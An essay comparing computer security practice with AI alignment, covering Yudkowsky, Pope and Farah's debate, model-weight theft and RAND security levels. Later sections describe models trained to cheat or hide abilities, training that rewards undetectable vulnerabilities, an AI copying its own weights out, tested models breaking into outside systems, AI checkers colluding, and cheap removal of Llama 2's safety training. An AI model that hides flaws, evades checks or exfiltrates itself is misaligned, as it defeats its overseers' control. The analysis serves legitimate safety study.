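The dialogue divides security mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper skill is removing the assumptions a defence depends on. An ordinary paranoid programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key, perhaps encrypting it with seven more keys hidden in seven places. But an attacker who can read one hidden file has probably found a way to read them all, so the seven layers fail together. A programmer with the deeper skill stores only hashes of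 the passwords, and no longer has to assume that the file stays secret.

Some companies used to send customers email from an invented address at donotreply.com, and assumed that replies went nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, along with bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever employee might have predicted this, but a company that only sent mail from addresses it owned would not have needed anyone to predict it.

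Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI when somebody told him that a system was unlikely to improve itself very fast overnight. He answered that safety should not depend on that guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer has checked it. He also thought it should use only methods its operator has approved, so that nobody has to notice a bad method in time to forbid it.

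This is sensible engineering even for people who think a sudden leap is very unlikely. But it gives designers no way to know when they have removed enough assumptions. No number of years without an incident could show that one of these precautions was unnecessary, which is the same problem Herley raised about passwords.

### Twenty years of broken software

*Security Mindset* (2022) is a LessWrong post by a security professional who had attacked and defended systems for a living since 2000. It turns the comparison between computer security and advanced AI into a list of principles. The post begins by saying that safety does not happen by accident. Its author used to ask programmers for three "abuser stories" with every new feature, such as a customer who tries to pay minus $100 and get a refund.

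The post also warns against lists of forbidden things. One client had the same flaw year after year because its programmers blocked only the attack in the last report and didn't fix the cause. The post still recommends making such lists, because the industry needed many examples of this flaw before it understood the proper fix, but AI researchers may not get many examples of a disaster.

Incentives mattered most in practice. The best predictor of an organisation's defect rate was how much its leaders supported security, and one employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. The post's author proposes bounties, eventually of up to a billion dollars, for exposing reckless AI projects, but is more pessimistic about proof. After years of work, he or she could make only about 80 per cent of web flaws impossible for programmers to introduce, often by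 taking a dangerous ability away from them, and AI researchers would probably not accept similar limits.

The post concludes that we should expect nothing better than "total annihilation" from an unaligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Its principles have better support than this conclusion. Cash machines show the power of incentives, and Android shows what removing a class of flaws can do. But the author admits to relying on intuition about how the disaster would happen. The inference from flaws to ruin also fails for most computer owners, who run flawed software all year without serious harm.

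### No enemy in the training run

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in 2023. Later that year Sharmake Farah, who posts as Noosphere89, quoted and extended Pope's reply in *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*.

Pope pointed out that neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, can withstand changes that would break other systems. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers with little loss of performance, join parts of two networks, or double the training data, and the result usually works. By contrast, a rocket would explode if its fuel tanks were doubled in size, and a cryptographic system may protect nothing if two of its steps are in the wrong order.

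These facts concern accidents and casual changes, and are weak evidence about deliberate search. The program in Yudkowsky's example would also survive a billion random inputs a second. Pope accepted that ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI intended in most ordinary conversations but failed when a user looked hard for the right words.

His better argument is that nobody is looking for the right words during training. A defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. The training process does not change to defeat an alignment method, so a method that works 99 per cent of the time will continue to do so. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI system would be an adversary once it existed, but the aim is to avoid creating one.

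If Pope is right, alignment escapes one of the worst features of computer security, which is that good defences wear out. But 99 per cent may still be too low. If companies used the method on 100 systems, and each failure were independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one misaligned system could do, which the comparison with hacking cannot tell us.

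Farah added a reason to expect training to remove hidden goals. At each step, training calculates how a tiny change to each number in the network would affect its errors, then adjusts all the numbers together, so a part of the network pursuing some other goal could not shield itself. The post concedes that this applies fully only when the system cannot influence the data it learns from. That is a large concession, because companies rely on reinforcement learning for their leading models. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives rewards for the results, so its own behaviour helps to decide what it learns next.

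### Remembering only the failures

Farah also distrusted the pessimists' evidence. In the comments on the post, he cited lc's essay to argue that security specialists notice failures and overlook successes. He thought people who worry about AI do the same, so the risk could be far lower than they believe.

His example was the "optimisation demon", a pattern inside a system under training that exploits weaknesses in the training process to preserve itself. Somebody produced one in a very artificial setting with 16 dimensions, meaning 16 numbers for training to adjust. About two and a half years later, somebody else tried 1,000 dimensions, still tiny by the standards of real networks, and got very different results. These were weak evidence that demons become rarer as systems grow. Farah thought far fewer people had heard of the second experiment than of the first.

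Such a bias probably exists, but correcting for it makes less difference than Farah hoped. Suppose that researchers publicise 90 per cent of alarming results and 30 per cent of reassuring ones, and that readers see 30 alarming results and ten reassuring ones. The researchers must have found about 33 of each, so the correction lowers the alarming share only from 75 to 50 per cent. Bias alone could make a danger with odds of one to 100,000 look as likely as not only if alarming evidence were 100,000 times as likely as reassuring evidence to reach the public.

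Farah's post claimed reductions at least that large. It suggested that the evidence, including how reliably people acquire human values, could lower the risk of catastrophe by five to 15 orders of magnitude, a factor of between 100,000 and a million billion. One reader answered that arguments of this kind could justify estimates between 10 and 90 per cent, but nothing more extreme. Another called the post absurdly overconfident, and would have faulted Yudkowsky for the same thing. Farah later changed the title to say that he no longer endorsed this version and would post a new one. We should therefore not treat its figures as his settled opinion, but we should still judge the individual arguments on their merits.

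Money is also a less obvious source of bias here than in computer security. In a note in the essay, lc describes alignment researchers as sincere and says their funding hardly depended on how likely disaster seemed.

Another commenter thought that Pope and Farah had misunderstood the term, since security mindset is a way of looking for failures, not of estimating how often they occur. Schneier's well-known example is a toy company that sold ant farms with a card for buyers to post to get their ants. He realised that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. He could notice this without believing that many people receive unwanted ants.

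That answers Farah's objection, but it also weakens the pessimists' case. The 2022 post uses security mindset both to show that alignment plans depend on doubtful assumptions and to argue that disaster is nearly certain. If security mindset is only a method of search, it can support the first claim but not the second.

### A demonstration nobody wants

People in computer security guard against unfounded alarm by demanding a proof of concept. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar demand of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they say relies on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables where readers would expect evidence.

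Nobody can safely meet the demand for a demonstration of the worst case. A later reviewer of lc's essay wrote, "I wouldn't even want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence!" Security researchers can break a copy of a program and then restart it, and engineers could still repair the internet after the Morris worm. If an AI disaster could happen only once, nobody could recover from a full demonstration of it.

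Good behaviour by today's systems cannot settle the matter either. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* compares it with the behaviour of squirrels. Natural selection favoured reproduction in both squirrels and humans, yet humans invented birth control. Squirrels aren't clever enough to do that, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do if they were cleverer. The 300 quiet organisation-years discussed earlier were informative because the chance of a breach stayed the same from year to year, whereas the abilities that might make an AI system dangerous are growing.

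An argument can sometimes replace a demonstration. In 2006 cryptographers held a conference on ciphers that could resist quantum computers, although the best demonstration of the threat was a quantum computer that had factored 15 into 3 and 5. They already had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer would break the ciphers in use. Nobody has a comparable proof about the goals of future AI systems, so sceptics have more reason to ask for experiments.

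How much proof someone needs also depends on what they claim. A person who says a program has a particular flaw should demonstrate it. A programmer who says the program almost certainly has no flaws needs more evidence than a colleague who doubts it. Decades of broken promises about software justify the colleague's doubts, and AI has no such record. Still, confident predictions of doom and confident predictions of safety both need more support than "I am not sure". The reviewer of lc's essay suggested a gentler slogan along these lines: produce a proof of concept, or admit that you're unsure.

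Researchers make smaller demonstrations by deliberately training "model organisms", AI models that cheat, hide their abilities or only pretend to share their developers' aims. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists them among the models that companies keep for internal use. Model organisms prove that training can produce such behaviour, much as a sample program with a deliberate mistake proves that the mistake is dangerous. To learn whether ordinary training produces the behaviour, researchers have to repeat the experiment under realistic conditions, as the second test of optimisation demons began to do.

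### Pressure without malice

Two posts discuss Pope's point that training involves no adversary. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* observes that nobody can break a true security assumption by force, as they could a lock. Developers are in danger only if an assumption is false, and a learning system's first job is to find out what is true or false.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* gives an example from biology. Michael Wade repeatedly selected populations of insects that had few adults. In some of the populations, the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae, rather than breeding with restraint as one might have hoped. This happened without anything in the laboratory working against Wade, because he selected only for a low number of adults, which could come about in several ways.

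The same can happen with an AI programmer. Suppose its developers reward good code and deduct marks for every vulnerability they find. Code with vulnerabilities they cannot find gets full marks, so training encourages the system to write it. A more capable system would do this better, so the developers would be safer with a weaker one. The post treats this preference for a weaker system as the sign of an adversarial situation, even if the system has no wish to harm anybody.

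A commenter objected that false assumptions can do harm whether or not the system discovers them, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. An intelligent system might also discover a false assumption and do nothing about it. Both objections are fair, and the argument does not show how often developers' assumptions are false. But it does offer a practical way to decide when security methods are worth the effort, by asking whether greater ability would make the outcome worse. For the AI programmer it would, and its developers' assumption that they can find the flaws is a poor one, given that the flaw in NGINX went undetected through 18 years of public scrutiny.

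### People who attack with AI

Part of the disagreement comes from treating AI safety as one task. It includes protecting society from people who attack with AI, protecting AI models from theft, and guarding against AI systems that turn on their operators. Lessons from computer security apply more to some of these tasks than to others.

Lessons from computer security apply almost unchanged to people who attack with AI, because they too have budgets, prefer easy targets and adapt when a method stops working. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, expects AI to find vulnerabilities in "all sorts of other systems of rules" besides software. One example is a tax loophole, which a legislature may take years to close, whereas Mozilla can fix a browser in days.

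The comparison is weaker where attackers don't want money or where repairs are slow. Herley's argument about profit would not apply to somebody who wanted to start an epidemic. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that biological threats take longer to detect than cyber threats, and that defences against them take longer to develop and distribute.

Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this helps only while the company controls the model. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work on security at Anthropic, says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model anyone could download. A thief could do the same to a stolen model.

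### Stealing a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They hold nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run it. Protecting them is an ordinary computer security problem, except that the file is unusually valuable. A RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) identified 38 distinct ways to attack and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

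| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic criminals, such as those who send mass phishing emails |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in most of their top-priority operations |

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Lisa Thiergart gave a similar estimate in a talk, *Security*, and thought the most advanced companies might be starting on SL4. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run and limits how fast data can leave its network. Companies do not publish their levels, so these are all informed guesses.

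Recent lapses do not suggest that the guesses are too low. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview and then the source code of one of its products. In April unauthorised people reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day of its limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but these were simple mistakes, and a state agency would try harder.

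Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company needs to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including theft. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 safety policy recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names the security level SL4. Anthropic's proposed framework for regulation (2026) counts the theft of a model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident".

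Ladish supports his pessimism with famous thefts. Chinese spies took designs for the F-35 fighter by starting with less secure contractors, and stole 22 million American personnel records. The gang Lapsus$ got 71,000 Nvidia employees' usernames and passwords without a zero-day. These attacks all succeeded, so we can't infer from them how often a well-defended company loses its secrets. But many other thefts may be unknown, since Ladish says most targets on leaked American intelligence lists never appeared in public reports of attacks.

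The lesson about incentives applies best to advanced AI. Ladish guesses that SL5 would cost about a third of a company's AI budget, and cites RAND's estimate that some of the research could take five years. A company that paid for it alone would fall behind its rivals, while the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. He therefore thinks governments will have to help.

Defenders do have one advantage that a bank with millions of customers lacks, because a model's weights are a very large file that few people need to move. Suppose that the weights fill two terabytes and that an intruder can send out ten gigabytes a day without raising an alarm. The theft would take 200 days, while Mandiant's median time for discovering spies was 122 days. This limit on outgoing data is useless if the intruder can switch it off or an employee can walk out with a disk. It also does little to protect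 the ideas behind a model, some of which a departing employee could explain in conversation. RAND lists 44 ways to steal such ideas, and considers the ideas harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation.

Patching a system can't undo the theft of a model's weights. But open-weight models are only about half a year behind the leading models in hacking ability, so a thief who wants to use the stolen model for hacking gains a lead of only months.

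### When the intruder is the AI system

An AI model that a company uses internally might try to copy its weights to an outside computer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as an insider threat, and established defences against insiders apply directly to it. For example, a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy, an employee or a program is sending it.

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. These incidents are good evidence that companies need ordinary security around their tests, but they do little to show that the models had goals of their own.

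Developers can examine an AI model far more closely than an employer can examine a suspected spy. They can read and change every number in it, and run it thousands of times in invented situations. The researcher Nora Belrose, whom Farah quotes, therefore calls such a system a "white box". Steven Byrnes replied that it was a black box with a button for training on the front, because nobody can reliably say why it gave one answer rather than another. Both descriptions are accurate, because being able to inspect a system does not guarantee understanding it. For example, anyone could read NGINX's code, but that did not mean anyone understood what it would do.

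Companies may use AI to check other AI, since people cannot read everything a fast system produces. If the checker is a copy of the model it checks, the two may share the same flaw or even cooperate, and the extra layer would then add little protection.

Pope's and Yudkowsky's arguments apply at different times. While developers are choosing what to reward, they have no opponent, and they can learn from methods that work most of the time. Once they give a trained system passwords and access to their network, they have to consider that training may have gone wrong, so a method that usually works may not be enough.

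Bianco's advice to concentrate on catching intruders after they get in has a counterpart in AI safety. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) claims that "detection is more important than prevention" and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. The first claim is much easier to accept for someone who also accepts the second. A company that catches a model copying files can shut it down and change how it trains the next one, provided that people are still able to do so after the first serious attempt.
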